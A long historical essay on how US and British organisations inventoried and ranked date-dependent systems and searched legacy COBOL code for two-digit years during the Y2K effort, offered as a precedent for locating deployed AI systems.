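# The Y2K Inventory: How Date-Dependent Systems Were Found in the Late 1990s, and What It Implies for Finding Deployed AI

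## The two-digit year and why systems had to be found

The Year 2000 (Y2K) problem was the risk that computer systems which stored or assumed a two-digit year would misread dates from 2000 onward. A program that stored 1997 as 97 would store 2000 as 00, the same way it would store 1900. In the second half of the 1990s, governments and firms in many countries tried to find every program and piece of equipment with this fault and deal with it before 1 January 2000. To do so, each organisation needed an inventory of its systems that recorded their owners, connections and Y2K status. Few other efforts have tried to find one kind of computer system almost everywhere by a fixed date, so Y2K is a natural precedent to examine for anyone who wants to find all the AI systems now in use.

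The two-digit year began as a way to save money on computer memory in the 1950s and 1960s, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Farmer, Lefkon and colleagues' *CEO/CIO*, part of a Y2K handbook for executives, reprints a bulletin on the savings from the US standards institute NIST. According to the bulletin, adding two digits to each record in a file of 100 million would have taken up at least 100 megabytes of disk, at a time when 15 to 20 megabytes cost upwards of $20,000. At that price, the extra disk space for that one file would have cost $100,000 or more.

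Programmers also expected their work to be gone by 2000. Alan Greenspan, who wrote such programs in the 1960s and 1970s and later chaired the US Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that nobody had imagined them lasting more than a few years. The remark appears in a lecture by a software engineer who led Deloitte & Touche's international Y2K consultancy, Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*

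### How the arithmetic failed

Mesterharm (1996), who was in charge of computer systems at the US Social Security Administration (SSA), gave a House subcommittee a simple example in *Statement by Dean Mesterharm*. The SSA has to work out people's ages. A program that calculates the number of years from 31 December 1995 to 31 December 2005 gets 2005 − 1995 = 10 if it stores years as four digits, but 05 − 95 = −90 if it stores them as two.

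The same calculation had already gone wrong for people born before 1900. Thomas recounts that in 1992 a 104-year-old woman in Winona, in the United States, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds. Her birth year was recorded as 88, so subtracting it from 92 gave her age as 4.

Two-digit years also caused sorting errors. Many business systems stored dates as year, month, day, so sorting the numbers also sorted the dates. Christmas Day 1999 became 991225 and 10 January 2000 became 000110. Because the second number is smaller, a program listing the oldest entries first would put the January date ahead of Christmas and everything else from the twentieth century.

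In the handbook by Farmer and colleagues, the consultant Milt Habeck imagined what this could do to a factory. In October 1999 the stock program calculates that the factory must order boric acid in January 2000. It files the order under 00, which it treats as 1900. It then checks for future deliveries, finds none, and places another order, repeating this until somebody shuts it down.

### Clocks, and the dates that programs process

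A National Academies Press study of the US Air Force's Y2K work distinguishes two kinds of time in a computer system. "System time" is the current time, which chips and operating systems depend on. "Functional time" is the range of dates a program needs to do its job, such as expiry dates, birth dates and delivery schedules.

Faults in system time appeared at the rollover from 31 December 1999 to 1 January 2000. Personal computers were a common example. Thomas explains that the battery-powered clock in many of them advanced only the last two digits of the year and kept the century in a separate memory location, normally set to 19. After midnight, such a machine could report the year as 1900. The DOS operating system accepted only dates from 1980 to 2099, so it rejected 1900 and used a default date in 1980 instead. On many machines, the owner could fix this by setting the date once by hand.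 On some, the start-up software undid the correction at each start, and the owner had to replace that software or the whole computer.

Faults in functional time occurred when a program first had to handle a date after 1999, which for long-range planning could be many years before 2000. The SSA had its first date problem in 1988 and started work on it in 1989, as Mesterharm said in Route Fifty's *Fixing code for turn of century will cost government big bucks* (1995).

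Habeck's analysis of one large manufacturer's software shows how the failures spread out over time. He took a product scheduled for manufacture in January 2000 and asked when each part of the software would first need a date that it could not handle:

| Part of the software | First date problem | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | October 1996 | Retest dates for production samples sort as overdue |
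| Material requirements planning | December 1997 | Wrong release dates for orders |
| Purchasing | June 1998 | No enquiries on orders that span the century |
| General ledger | October 1998 | Faulty accounting periods |
| Customer orders | November 1999 | Orders shipped in December look overdue at once |
| Inventory management | January 2000 | Stock history in the wrong order |

These are predictions from a consultant who was urging firms to act, and the dates would differ in another company. But it follows from the logic that the further ahead a program looks, the earlier it fails. Some card terminals in British shops looked only four working days ahead, and Thomas describes how they began rejecting cards in December 1999.

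Two-digit years could be ambiguous even in systems that held no dates from 2000 or later. In the late 1960s, according to National Academies Press, power engineers in Uruguay wanted to use river records going back to 1890 in a database with two-digit years. They had to invent a code to distinguish the 1890s from the 1990s.

The hardest case, according to the same study, was when two systems each handled dates correctly but failed together because one sent dates in a form that the other misread. If the owners of one system changed its date format as part of a repair, a connected system that nobody had touched might stop working. The SSA worried about this because every US employer with 250 or more employees sent it earnings records on magnetic media, and Mesterharm thought it unlikely that they would all convert at the same time.

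Two smaller problems added to the work. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year unless it is divisible by 100, but a year divisible by 400 is always a leap year. So 2000 had a 29 February. Programmers who knew only the rule about 4 got this right by luck, while those who also knew the rule about 100 but not the one about 400 got it wrong. Programmers had also used 99 and 00 as codes for instructions or markers such as "ignore this record" or "last record in the file". The NIST bulletin describes a bank whose tape software took a year of 00 to mean that a tape was free for reuse. In 1995 the bank made irreplaceable backups marked to be kept until 31 December 2000, and only an observant operator saved them from being overwritten.

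### Expansion and windowing

One of the two main repairs was expansion, which meant storing all four digits of the year. It removed the ambiguity for good, but the owner had to change programs, files and databases together, along with every outside system that exchanged data with them. Thomas calls it the best solution and a costly one.

Windowing left the two-digit years in the data and changed the program to infer the century from a cut-off year. In Thomas's example, 00 to 19 mean 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 mean 1920 to 1999. With this window, Mesterharm's subtraction correctly gives 10, because the program reads 05 as 2005 and 95 as 1995. But if someone was born in 1915, the program reads 15 as 2015 and calculates that the person is minus 10 years old in 2005. A window covers only a hundred years, so it suits invoices better than birth dates.

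Connected systems also had to use the same window. The handbook by Farmer and colleagues puts the cut-off at 1930, so 25 means 2025, but under Thomas's window it means 1925. A loan due in 2025 would be read as overdue since 1925 if its record passed from a system using the handbook's window to one using Thomas's. Small errors were also easy to make. The handbook's text assigns 30 and above to the 1900s, but its one-line formula tests for years greater than 30 and so turns 30 into 2030.

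Windowing was cheaper and quicker to test, and time was short. Dick Lefkon, the handbook's editor, warned executives that they could fully convert only 40 to 60 percent of their programs before the deadline. Some organisations mixed the methods. The SSA, for example, expanded the years in its major databases but kept two digits on its crowded staff screens, where the software worked out the century. A fixed window would eventually run out. A "sliding" window avoided this by moving its cut-off forward each year, but it required more complicated code.

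### Five phases, and the place of the inventory

None of these repairs was difficult in itself. "It's an easy problem. The problem is you have to go through your code," Mesterharm told Route Fifty. The SSA had more than 30 million lines of code, and he estimated that making and testing the changes would take about 300 people a year. The NIST bulletin reports that organisations generally had to modify only 1 or 2 percent of their code. But they had to analyse all of it to find the parts that needed changing.

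Before that, they had to know what they owned. The Air Force study from National Academies Press compares a computer system with a faulty roof on a base. Anybody could see the roof, who used it, and which parts broke the building code. It was far from obvious where a computer system was, where it began and ended, or who used it and for what.

The US General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, built a management plan around this difficulty. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997) divides the work of a federal agency into five phases:

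1. Awareness: the agency defines the problem, wins the support of its senior managers and appoints a team.
2. Assessment: it identifies its core work, lists the systems behind that work, ranks them and plans what to do with each.
3. Renovation: it converts, replaces or retires the systems it has chosen.
4. Validation: it tests the results, both one by one and together.
5. Implementation: it puts the changed systems into daily use.

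The aim was to make systems Y2K compliant, which GAO defined as able to process dates accurately within and between the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, including leap years. Other bodies worded the definition differently.

The inventory belongs to the assessment phase, and GAO calls it the "necessary foundation" for planning. Agencies needed it to rank their systems. They did not expect to fix everything, so they had to put mission-critical systems first, meaning those whose failure would stop essential work. GAO also told them to rank systems by when each would probably fail, because some faults would appear in 1996 and others in 2000. The later phases relied on the inventory too. In renovation, a team that changed a date format had to warn the owners of every connected system, and could identify them from an inventory that recorded connections. Validation had to test systems both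 individually and together. During implementation, repaired and unrepaired systems would run side by side for a time, with temporary programs translating dates between them.

If nobody listed a system during the assessment stage, nobody scheduled its repair or testing, and it first had to handle the new dates when they arrived. For this reason, GAO told agencies to look beyond the computer department, to things such as telephone switches and building equipment.

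The timetable was tight. GAO wanted renovation finished by the middle of 1998, because testing might take more than a year and over half the budget. By the end of August 1997, only 12 of the 24 largest departments and agencies had reported completing assessment. The other 12 accounted for about 70 percent of the estimated federal cost.

### From a date standard to national programmes

Official action came slowly. The National Bureau of Standards' *Representation for Calendar Date and Ordinal Date for Information Interchange* (1988) set a four-digit year for data exchanged between federal agencies, but allowed them to drop the first two digits where the century "is to be implied". It only encouraged agencies to use the standard. A change notice in March 1996 added firmer wording, which "highly recommends" four digits and instructs agencies not to exchange two-digit years. The Air Force study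 wrongly dates that wording to 1988.

The main public bodies then followed within about four years:

- November 1995: a US interagency committee on the problem began to meet under the SSA's leadership. Mesterharm recalled that only a few representatives came at first.
- 1996: British government departments and industry groups set up Taskforce 2000 to raise awareness among firms. Only 8 percent of the organisations in a British survey the year before had carried out a full audit, Thomas notes.
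- February 1997: GAO released its five-phase guide in draft. Willemssen (1997), in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, told Congress that the agency had also put the problem on its list of high-risk issues. The final guide followed in September.
- After the 1997 election: the new British government created Action 2000, whose budget grew from £1 million to £17 million.
- Early 1998: President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion by executive order, and John Koskinen became its chair, as the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem records.
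- May 1998: the G8 governments put the problem on the formal agenda of their Birmingham summit.
- November 1998: NIST's *Representation of Calendar Date for Information Interchange* (1998) replaced the 1988 standard, in part to carry out the council's aims.
- February 1999: the International Y2K Cooperation Center opened under United Nations auspices, with money from the World Bank and less than eleven months to go.

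## How an organisation listed and ranked its systems

An organisation could begin its inventory by listing what was in its computer rooms or by identifying which systems its work needed. In its September 1997 guide, GAO told US agencies to begin with their work.

### The steps in GAO's guide

GAO divided the assessment phase into 17 steps. An agency first defined Y2K compliance. It then named its core business areas, such as collecting taxes or paying benefits, and judged how much harm a Y2K failure would do in each. After that, it listed its systems, one business area at a time.

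The order mattered because managers could not tell from a list of machines what would stop if one failed. Going through the business areas also revealed systems that several areas shared, which each department might otherwise have left for another to list.

For every system, GAO wanted a record of:

- the business area or process that it supported
- its platform (the hardware and software it ran on), programming languages and database software
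- its operating system and utilities
- its telecommunications
- its interfaces, meaning its connections to other systems inside and outside the agency
- its owners
- whether the agency had the source code and documentation, and whether they were adequate.

The agency then searched these records for anything it could not repair. GAO treated a program as non-repairable if its source code, the text that programmers write and edit, was missing. For everything else, the agency estimated what conversion or replacement would take.

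The agency then ranked its systems by importance. Mission-critical systems had to be ready, those supporting important functions should be, and those supporting marginal functions could wait. GAO gave no formula for weighing the effect of a failure against its expected date, so an agency might have had reason to start with either a minor system due to fail in 1998 or a vital one due to fail in 2000. The agency also had to identify any systems it would not be able to convert in time.

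The record below is an invented illustration of what one entry might have contained after these steps.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Monthly disability payments |
| Business area | Paying benefits |
| Platform | Mainframe at the main data centre |
| Languages and database | COBOL, a business programming language; a database bought in 1979 |
| Operating system and utilities | The manufacturer's operating system; a utility that sorts files by date |
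| Telecommunications | Leased lines to 40 field offices |
| Internal interfaces | Takes names and addresses from the claims register |
| External interfaces | Sends payment files to the Treasury; receives death notices from the states |
| Owner | Benefits division; the computer department maintains the programs |
| Source code and documentation | Source code for 212 of 215 programs; manual last revised in 1986 |
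| Non-repairable items | The 3 programs without source code |
| Effect of failure | Mission-critical: payments would stop |
| Expected failure date | January 1999, when the system first schedules reviews a year ahead |

Most of these entries would require someone to act. The agency has to replace three programs, warn the Treasury and the states before it changes any date format, and finish a year before 2000 begins. A missing entry could cause new failures. If nobody had recorded the link with the states, for example, the agency might repair its own dates and find that it could no longer read the death notices.

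GAO's final assessment step was to look for vulnerable systems outside the computer department. These were easy to overlook. A Navy test range in Hawaii reported monthly on 24 test and evaluation systems and had also counted 817 systems in its facilities. But the DoD Inspector General's *Year 2000 Initiatives at the Pacific Missile Range Facility* (1998), an internal audit, found that the range had left out the systems on its three boats, which launched underwater targets and recovered torpedoes. The range called this an oversight and added them to its list. Its Y2K contact described the boats as largely mechanical with some electronics, which may be why the range missed them.

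### The Defense Department's central database

When its Y2K work began, the US Defense Department already had a central database of systems, called Defense Integration Support Tools (DIST). It had been designed to track systems in a modernisation programme. According to Route Fifty's *Beat the clock*, use of DIST had been mandatory since 1994, but the list was still far from complete.

In November 1996 the department's systems chief, Emmett Paige Jr., and its chief financial officer, John Hamre, threatened to withhold money for any systems and interfaces that units had not registered by 31 December. Carla von Bernewitz, the Y2K programme manager in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, explained that a system missing from the repository "isn't important enough to be funded".

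The deadline was later moved to 15 January, then 5 March, then 18 April 1997, according to GAO's *Defense Computers* (1997). After the last date passed, the agency that ran DIST said it would set another because it had not finished upgrading the database. Units had little reason to fear the penalty, since it was postponed each time the deadline moved.

GAO studied DIST from November 1996 to July 1997, interviewing its managers and users and analysing its contents. The database listed just over 9,000 systems, though the department had tens of thousands. The Air Force's Y2K team had found more than 1,100 systems in DIST that were not in its own database, and the Army's team had found a discrepancy of over 200. Representatives of the Air Force, the Army and DIST agreed that the services' own lists were more accurate, because DIST was full of duplicate, outdated and erroneous entries. GAO could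 not have told this from the mismatches alone, since the Air Force team might have missed real systems that DIST held.

Many entries were also nearly empty. Each should have had more than 140 items of information, but managers often typed in the minimum that the database would accept, which could be just a name. That was enough to register a system, and so presumably enough to protect its funding. In February 1997 the department checked the 223 entries for "migration systems", which belonged to the modernisation programme, and found large gaps:

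| Missing from the entry | Share of the 223 systems | Why a Y2K team needed it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer installations where the system ran | 77% | To find the system |
| Hardware | 68% | To check the clock and other components |
| System software | 61% | To check whether the software could handle 2000 |
| Interfaces with other systems | 55% | To warn the owners of connected systems |
| Organisation responsible | 26% | To give somebody the job |

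The last row means about 58 systems had no responsible organisation on record. DIST's designers built it to track these systems in particular, so its other entries were probably no more complete.

Wrong entries could do more harm than missing ones. In clinical health, civilian personnel and transport, the DIST inventory listed 92 old systems as closed by April 1996, but the managers in charge told GAO that only 43 had closed. The other 49 were still running, and nobody would plan repairs for a system recorded as retired.

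Part of the trouble was that units were unsure what counted as a system until the department issued criteria in 1997. Units then had to register every mission-critical, migration or legacy system, every system that cost more than $2 million a year to operate, and anything that connected to one of these. All other systems needed only a single line in a separate report. Units also had to enter weapons systems, although DIST had no suitable fields for them or for embedded systems, the computers built into equipment.

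Units also could not search the database themselves and had to ask its managers to run a query. Officials told GAO that they had come to distrust the data and were reluctant to use it, which left them with even less incentive to keep it up to date.

Removing obsolete entries from the list carried its own risks. An entry that looked obsolete might describe an old system that was still running but had not been updated recently. A system that really was obsolete might have smaller ones attached to it that were still in use and hard to identify in the database. In January 1997 DIST officials expected to need 90 days just to choose a method for the purge. By July they still had not chosen one, and the department's June deadline for finishing the assessment phase had passed. They blamed a lack of money. The department had only recently given them $2.5 million for the upgrade.

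The Army and Air Force could fall back on their own lists, but the Navy had no service-wide inventory and was planning to rely on DIST. GAO also worried that a system that fell between the services' areas of ownership might not appear on any service's list, even if each list was good.

DIST did not last long enough for the improvements to help much. Route Fifty's *DOD agrees with IG, builds new system to track code work* reports that the department classified its contents as secret in February 1998, after the National Security Agency judged the database's vulnerability a threat to national security. DIST listed thousands of military systems with their interfaces and data exchanges, which would have been useful to attackers as well as repair teams. But the database was now on SIPRNET, a secret network that the Navy's repair teams could not use. "No one doing Y2K has SIPRNET access," the Navy's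 Y2K leader, Captain Clifford Szafran, complained in Nextgov's *NSA concerns could hamper DOD Y2K fix* (1998). The Navy began building its own database, which it hoped to have running by June. In March the department told all the services to stop using DIST to track Y2K work.

The DoD Inspector General published a report on the lessons of DIST in late June 1998. According to Route Fifty, it found that many of the entries were inaccurate and that the department had no viable central source of Y2K information. The department had already been working on a replacement since May. Representatives of the services and agencies agreed on the fields and removed those they did not need, and detailed information stayed in the services' own databases. The centre would now hold only what it needed for tracking and for reports to the White House budget office, instead of trying to collect 140 items on every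 system.

A better database could still hold false entries if people were afraid to report the truth. In Nextgov's *DOD reports more systems need Y2K fix* (1998), a Defense official named Curtis blamed false entries partly on pressure to report compliance by December 1998, "because we 'shot' the messengers".

### The Air Force's list and its ranking

The Air Force study quoted earlier gives a closer view of the people who had to fill in such lists. According to its opening chapter, the National Research Council's *Background* (2007), the council began planning the study with the Air Force early in 1998. The researchers expected Y2K to cause serious, visible failures, and one aim was to use these as a stand-in for enemy attacks on information systems. When the failures did not come, the researchers instead studied how the Air Force had managed its technology. They interviewed staff at Scott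 Air Force Base in March 2000 and held a workshop that April. The study quotes people from headquarters, from the major commands that supervise the bases, and from bases in the United States and Japan.

This testimony comes from people who had worked on the problem, some of whom wanted parts of the effort to continue. It is good evidence of how the listing and ranking could go wrong, but gives little idea of how often they did.

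The Air Force began with a unit-by-unit list called the Air Force All Systems Inventory. The owner field, one of GAO's simplest, was among the hardest to fill in, because one unit might have paid for a system and developed it with an outside company, while several others used it and another supported it. *Managing ICT Complexity*, the second chapter of the National Research Council's 2007 study, reports that Air Mobility Command, which runs military air transport, argued for months with the Air Force's Electronic Systems Center over who owned one piece of software. The inventory had separate fields for sponsor, owner and programme office, but units had to work out for themselves what these meant.

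Unclear ownership also gave people a reason to do less. National Academies Press' *Aligning Organizational and ICT Strategies* (chapter 3) reports that staff at one overseas base regarded 70 percent of their systems as outside local control and concluded that 70 percent of their assessment was already done. It also quotes staff at an American base who did not inventory systems they used but did not own. Central offices could only partly assess such systems, because each base adapted them to local equipment and needs.

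Other systems had never passed through a central office. Units bought equipment with government credit cards and connected it to the network, bypassing the normal approval process. "We have no central way of knowing what's on the network," said one interviewee. Staff had also written their own programs, with date formats that only the author might understand. Air Mobility Command had to upgrade one such program for Y2K just as its author was about to retire.

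A system on the list could still be hard to recognise, because units entered systems under pet names, acronyms, codes or descriptions, and people filled in the same fields differently. Units also had to report to several superiors. Air Mobility Command answered to three chains of command, each wanting much of the same data in its own format. One medical division estimated that dealing with guidance from five units took about half its Y2K effort.

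Headquarters asked units to rank their systems in four categories, from C1 for the most critical to C4 for the least. It defined the critical missions, but units found it difficult to decide which systems were critical to those missions, partly because the systems depended so heavily on one another.

The obligations and benefits attached to the label "mission-critical" also changed over time. An interviewee from the Air Force Communications Agency told the National Research Council that at first everybody claimed the label. The Office of the Secretary of Defense then gave mission-critical systems extra requirements and a deadline, and many systems were no longer labelled mission-critical. Later, units heard that mission-critical systems would get priority for money from Congress, and everybody wanted the label back. The definitions changed again when it emerged that the money would not cover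 certain things.

This account comes from one agency and gives no counts, but the department seems to have had the same suspicion at the time. According to the DoD Inspector General, in August 1998 the Secretary of Defense made the services responsible, from 1 October, for the accuracy of their lists of mission-critical systems. The services also had to explain each change in a system's designation within a month.

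The ranking made little difference to most of the work. It helped with the military's "thin line", the systems behind the most important joint operations, but all other systems went through much the same scrutiny. An interviewee at Air Mobility Command's headquarters recalled that staff put great effort into sorting their systems and "then we promptly paid absolutely no attention to categorization". The command's most critical command-and-control system went through the same process as a training CD about running aerial cargo ports.

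Another interviewee said that if a cargo tracking screen showed a C-5 transport had moved a load in 1949, anybody could see the mistake and work around it, whereas a date error in a fuel flow calculation could cause severe problems. The Air Force gave both kinds of fault equal urgency, which a working ranking would not have done.

One explanation for this is legal and political pressure. Staff were ordered to show "due diligence", and many took this to mean they had to check anything that anyone could mention. One interviewee said that the only acceptable reason for leaving something out was a guarantee that it could not go wrong, which nobody could give. Somebody who skipped a low-ranked (C4) system could still be blamed if it failed, and gained little personally from the time saved.

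The definition of compliance was another weak point. GAO had made defining it the first step, and many organisations borrowed their wording from the federal purchasing rules, which required a product to process dates "accurately". The National Research Council points out that testers could not tell whether this meant giving correct answers or merely not breaking down. The rules could also be read as covering every date from 1901 to 2100. Under that reading, the most common operating systems would have failed, because Windows dates at the time began in 1980 and UNIX dates ended in January 2038. Two careful people could therefore have recorded different Y2K statuses for the same system.

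### From systems to missions

By early 1999 the Air Force had largely switched from asking what technology it had and whether that technology was at risk to asking what it had to be able to do and which systems that required. It switched because a complete list of technology had proved very hard to make and testing every system for every possible fault was impossible. The list kept growing as a search for chips added things such as traffic lights and railway crossings. The National Research Council describes the same change in most organisations, with operating officers taking charge of the work from technical staff.

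Teams followed a "mission thread", the chain of systems that had to work together to complete an operational task. They added the connections between these systems to the existing databases and tested each chain from end to end, which could expose faults in the dates that systems exchanged.

It also allowed people to leave harmless faults alone. Lockheed Martin found that part of a product called CompuScene SE did not recognise 2000 as a leap year. Files created or changed on 29 February would have the wrong date stamp, but their contents would be unaffected. The company left the fault unfixed because it did not affect operations.

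GAO's guide had recommended in 1997 that organisations start from their work, but the Air Force began doing so with less than a year left before 2000. Its early lists were still useful because the teams tracing missions needed to know which systems existed and who looked after them.

Tracing missions still left gaps in knowledge because it depended on people who knew how a task was really done, and many of those who understood the links between systems had left in staff cuts or changed jobs. One interviewee described long meetings with all the experts present. Just before the test, somebody would discover that the system worked differently, and they had to redesign the test. A system that no expert remembered would not appear in the chain.

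### The lists after January 2000

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (September 2000), a review of the lessons from Y2K, reports that no federal agency had a complete inventory of its information technology before Y2K, according to John Koskinen, the chair of the President's Council. GAO found that many agencies by then considered their inventories valuable. The Environmental Protection Agency could see for the first time what hardware, software and licences each part of the organisation had. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had a list of its systems and their connections to each other and to outside partners, and had already used it for several department-wide projects.

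These were the agencies' own assessments, and GAO did not check them. GAO asked all 24 major departments and agencies for their lessons, and nine supplied formal documents. The review ended in August 2000, when a list that nobody had updated since January would still have been fairly accurate.

*Aligning Organizational and ICT Strategies* (National Academies Press) quotes an official at the Air Force's Air Mobility Command headquarters, interviewed in the spring of 2000: "Since the Y2K rollover, I haven't made one update." Before the rollover, the office had often updated the inventory daily or weekly. The data were already going out of date because units kept changing their equipment and software.

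Some of the lists were still in use. A member of the Air Force Communications and Information Center had consulted the All Systems Inventory the day before speaking to the researchers. But a second database, which linked systems to missions, had no permanent owner. The Communications Agency was trying to hand it over to another office. Other offices agreed that somebody needed it, but did not offer to take it. Keeping it current would take a lot of staff time, and offices no longer had money set aside for this, as they had during Y2K. The temporary office that had coordinated the Air Force's work was closing, and an official involved with it said nobody had arranged what would happen to its policies, funding or requirements.

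The Air Force had dropped a central inventory once before, according to staff at its Standard Systems Group, when computing moved from central machines to servers that each base could run itself. The official who had stopped making updates thought that people would maintain a list only if they had a use for its data. Until January 2000, they had needed the data to prepare for the deadline.

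## Searching legacy code for dates

For each system on its inventory, an organisation had to find where the programs used dates. Most of these programs were legacy code, meaning old software still in use, often poorly documented and written by people who had since left. Programmers searched the source code because they could read it, but the computer ran an executable, which a compiler had produced by translating source code into machine instructions. If the executable had been compiled from a different version of the source code than the one on file, a search could miss dates in the running program.

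### Matching the source code to the running program

Thomas spoke to 60 departmental IT directors from a single group in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. Not one felt sure of being able to recreate the department's most important systems without adding new faults. The usual reason they gave was that programmers had fixed and improved private copies of the code, documented nothing, and since moved to other jobs.

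Suppose one of these programmers had corrected a payroll mistake in 1994 in a private copy of the source code, then compiled that copy and put it into service. The official source code would still contain the mistake. A Y2K team that repaired and compiled the official version would bring the mistake back, and would miss any dates in the code the programmer had added. Thomas's story gives little idea of how often this happened, because it comes from one group of companies and because directors may lack confidence in source code that turns out to be fine.

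*Validating Year 2000 Compliance* (van Deursen, Klint and Sellink, 1997) describes two lists that could expose the gaps. One covers everything needed to build a system, including the source files and how they depend on each other. The other covers the executables and databases needed to run it. Comparing the lists would reveal any executable that had no source code.

If the team had source code that might not match the live program, it could compile the code, run both versions on the same data, and compare the output. Van Deursen and colleagues suggest this kind of "back-to-back" test for checking repairs, but it would work here too. Matching output would be good evidence only about the parts of the program that ran during the test.

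A program with no source code was non-repairable in GAO's terms. In principle, engineers could still record the executable's instructions as it ran and look for the ones that handled years. But the usual search for dates began with names, and an executable lacks most of the names that make source code readable.

### Searching for names

COBOL, the language of most business programs, had no built-in format for dates. A programmer could store a year as an ordinary two-digit number and give it any name. IBM's customer guide, *The Year 2000 and 2-Digit Dates* (1998), therefore gives a starting list of words to search for, including obvious ones such as YEAR and DATE, abbreviations such as DOB and YYMMDD, and weaker clues such as BEGIN and TERM. IBM also told teams to check code comments, screen layouts, report formats and design documents.

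A search tool could give each word a level of confidence, so that YEAR was treated as stronger evidence of a date than BEGIN. It could also keep a list of names to ignore, such as CURR in a program about currency, where it probably does not mean the current date.

The invented fragment below, in the style of COBOL, checks the year a licence expires and rejects anything before 1990 as a typing error.

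```
1  01 EXPIRY-YEAR    PIC 99.
2  01 WS-HOLD        PIC 99.
3  01 UPDATE-COUNT   PIC 99.

4  MOVE EXPIRY-YEAR TO WS-HOLD.
5  ADD 1 TO UPDATE-COUNT.
6  IF WS-HOLD < 90
7      PERFORM REJECT-LICENCE.
```

Lines 1 to 3 each set up a field that holds two digits. Line 4 copies the expiry year into WS-HOLD, a temporary field, and line 5 counts how many records the program has updated. Lines 6 and 7 reject the licence if the year is below 90. A licence that expires in 1998 passes, but the program rejects one that expires in 2000 because it stores that year as 00.

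A team searches this fragment for names that contain YEAR or DATE. The search produces one correct hit, EXPIRY-YEAR, and one false alarm, UPDATE, which contains DATE. It misses WS-HOLD, which holds a year but has a name that doesn't indicate this. The search flags lines 1, 3, 4 and 5, but not line 6, the one that needs repair.

A longer list of words would not have helped much with WS-HOLD. *Ten Myths About Y2K Inspections*, a column in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, criticizes companies for compiling their lists as if all programmers were "monolingual English speakers who never misspell a word". Van Deursen and colleagues, who worked in the Netherlands, also note that the list must match the language the programmers used for names and comments.

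Some tools examined the stored data instead. If the middle two digits of a six-digit field never exceed 12 in a million records, the field may well be a date, whatever its name. This method could not find WS-HOLD either, unless the program saved that field to a file. MC Press Online's *Chasing Names to Find Your Dates*, written to accompany a small search tool, says that searching names and searching data both have deficiencies, and that the best tools did both.

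### Tracing dates from field to field

A team could find WS-HOLD by tracing where the program sent the dates it had already found. In the example, tracing takes four steps:

1. Start with EXPIRY-YEAR, which the name search found.
2. Look for statements that copy it or calculate something from it. Line 4 copies it into WS-HOLD, so add WS-HOLD to the list of dates.
3. Look for statements that use WS-HOLD. Line 6 compares it with 90, so flag line 6.
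4. Repeat for each new field until there are no more to add.

UPDATE-COUNT is still on the list because the name search put it there. A person reading line 5 can see that it only counts updates and remove it.

| Stage | Dates found | Dates missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name search | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tracing | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Human review | 2 | 0 | 0 |

*Strategies for Solving the Y2K Problem* calls tracing "an essential step" for finding missed dates. It also recommends testing the list of names on sample code from the same application and adjusting the list to eliminate misses and minimize false alarms.

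Real programs had many more routes for a date to take. A program could pass a date to another program it called, or write the date to a file that a third program read a month later. Van Deursen and colleagues describe how a tool could follow dates between programs. It would first trace dates within each program and list those sent elsewhere. It would then use these lists to find dates arriving in other programs, trace them there, and repeat the process if that turned up more. COBOL also let programmers give the same piece of memory two names, so a date could appear under a second name without any statement copying it.

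Tracing could also mark too many fields as dates, because programmers often reused a temporary field for unrelated data. Van Deursen and colleagues give an example from the makers of a tool called Refine/2000. One section of a program copies a year into a field called TEMP, and from there into a field called ANV. Another section uses TEMP to copy the number of parts in an order. A crude tool marks TEMP as a date, along with everything copied into or out of it, including the number of parts. Refine/2000 avoided this by following only the statements that a particular year could affect. This technique, called program slicing, was more precise but took more computing.

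Some misses or false alarms were unavoidable. Van Deursen and colleagues prove that no tool can always find the smallest set of statements to correct. They imagine a program that runs a routine called P2 and then adds 1900 to a two-digit year. The addition needs correcting only if the program reaches it, which happens only if P2 stops. Determining whether a routine will stop is known as the halting problem, and no program can solve it for every possible routine.

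They conclude that no method can guarantee to find every case. This goes further than the proof. As they say earlier in the paper, a tool could avoid misses by flagging everything slightly suspicious, though no tool could find every fault and flag nothing else. In practice, they thought false alarms were harder to avoid than misses. Somebody had to read each false alarm, and a large system had millions of lines.

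### What human reviewers had to decide

Even careful readers could not classify some code. In a working business system, van Deursen and colleagues found a fragment that stored 1 January 2000 whenever the day, month or year it received was not a number. This was harmless while no real record had that date. Reviewers could not tell from the fragment what the system's other programs would do once real records had that date, and would have to ask somebody who knew the business.

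Other faults were in lines that a search would find easily. One program tested for leap years by checking whether the year was 92 or 96. Another counted every year divisible by 4 as a leap year except 2000, so 2000 was the only year before 2100 that it got wrong. A search for YEAR would flag both, but a reviewer looking only for two-digit years could approve the second because it used four digits.

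Mistakes like these remained in finished work. In *Stalking the Y2K Phantom Menace* (1999), an article in the computing trade magazine ESJ, the software researcher Capers Jones reported "a surprising number of missed leap years" in newly repaired programs. He also mentioned trouble with formulas that used dates indirectly.

### Errors in repaired code

The accuracy of the search tools was hard to measure. To calculate the share of dates that a tool missed, a team would need to know how many the code contained, which the search was meant to find out. Van Deursen and colleagues suggest estimating this share by comparing the tool's results with those of another tool, a human inspection or a test. They guess, without having measured it, that a method might be able to cover 99 percent of cases in ordinary code. Thomas recalls that the tools eventually became "extremely accurate", but gives no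 figure.

Re-inspection provides better evidence. By 1999 many organisations were paying for "independent verification and validation", in which a different company or tool searched the repaired code again. Route Fifty's *FAA and GSA do some final date code testing* (1999) describes one case at the Federal Supply Service, part of the US government's purchasing agency. The service began its Y2K work in 1995, after a five-year contract running past 1999 crashed a computer in its procurement office. Its chief information officer, Ray Hanline, said his staff were "kind of cocky because we thought everything was 100 percent clean". The company Primeon then checked a sample and found a few small but significant errors. It went on to audit 17 mission-critical systems, checking about 2.1 million lines of COBOL.

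The jet-engine maker Pratt & Whitney designed its re-inspection to test the original search as well as the repairs. According to CFO's *Testing the Code* (1999), the company ran a tool over 400 programs, including some that had been repaired and others in which the first search had found no dates. Dennis Blanchfield, who directed the company's Y2K programme, said that 3 percent of the repaired programs had "an additional change", presumably one that the first team had missed. The company had finished its repairs ahead of schedule, so a last-minute rush was probably not the cause.

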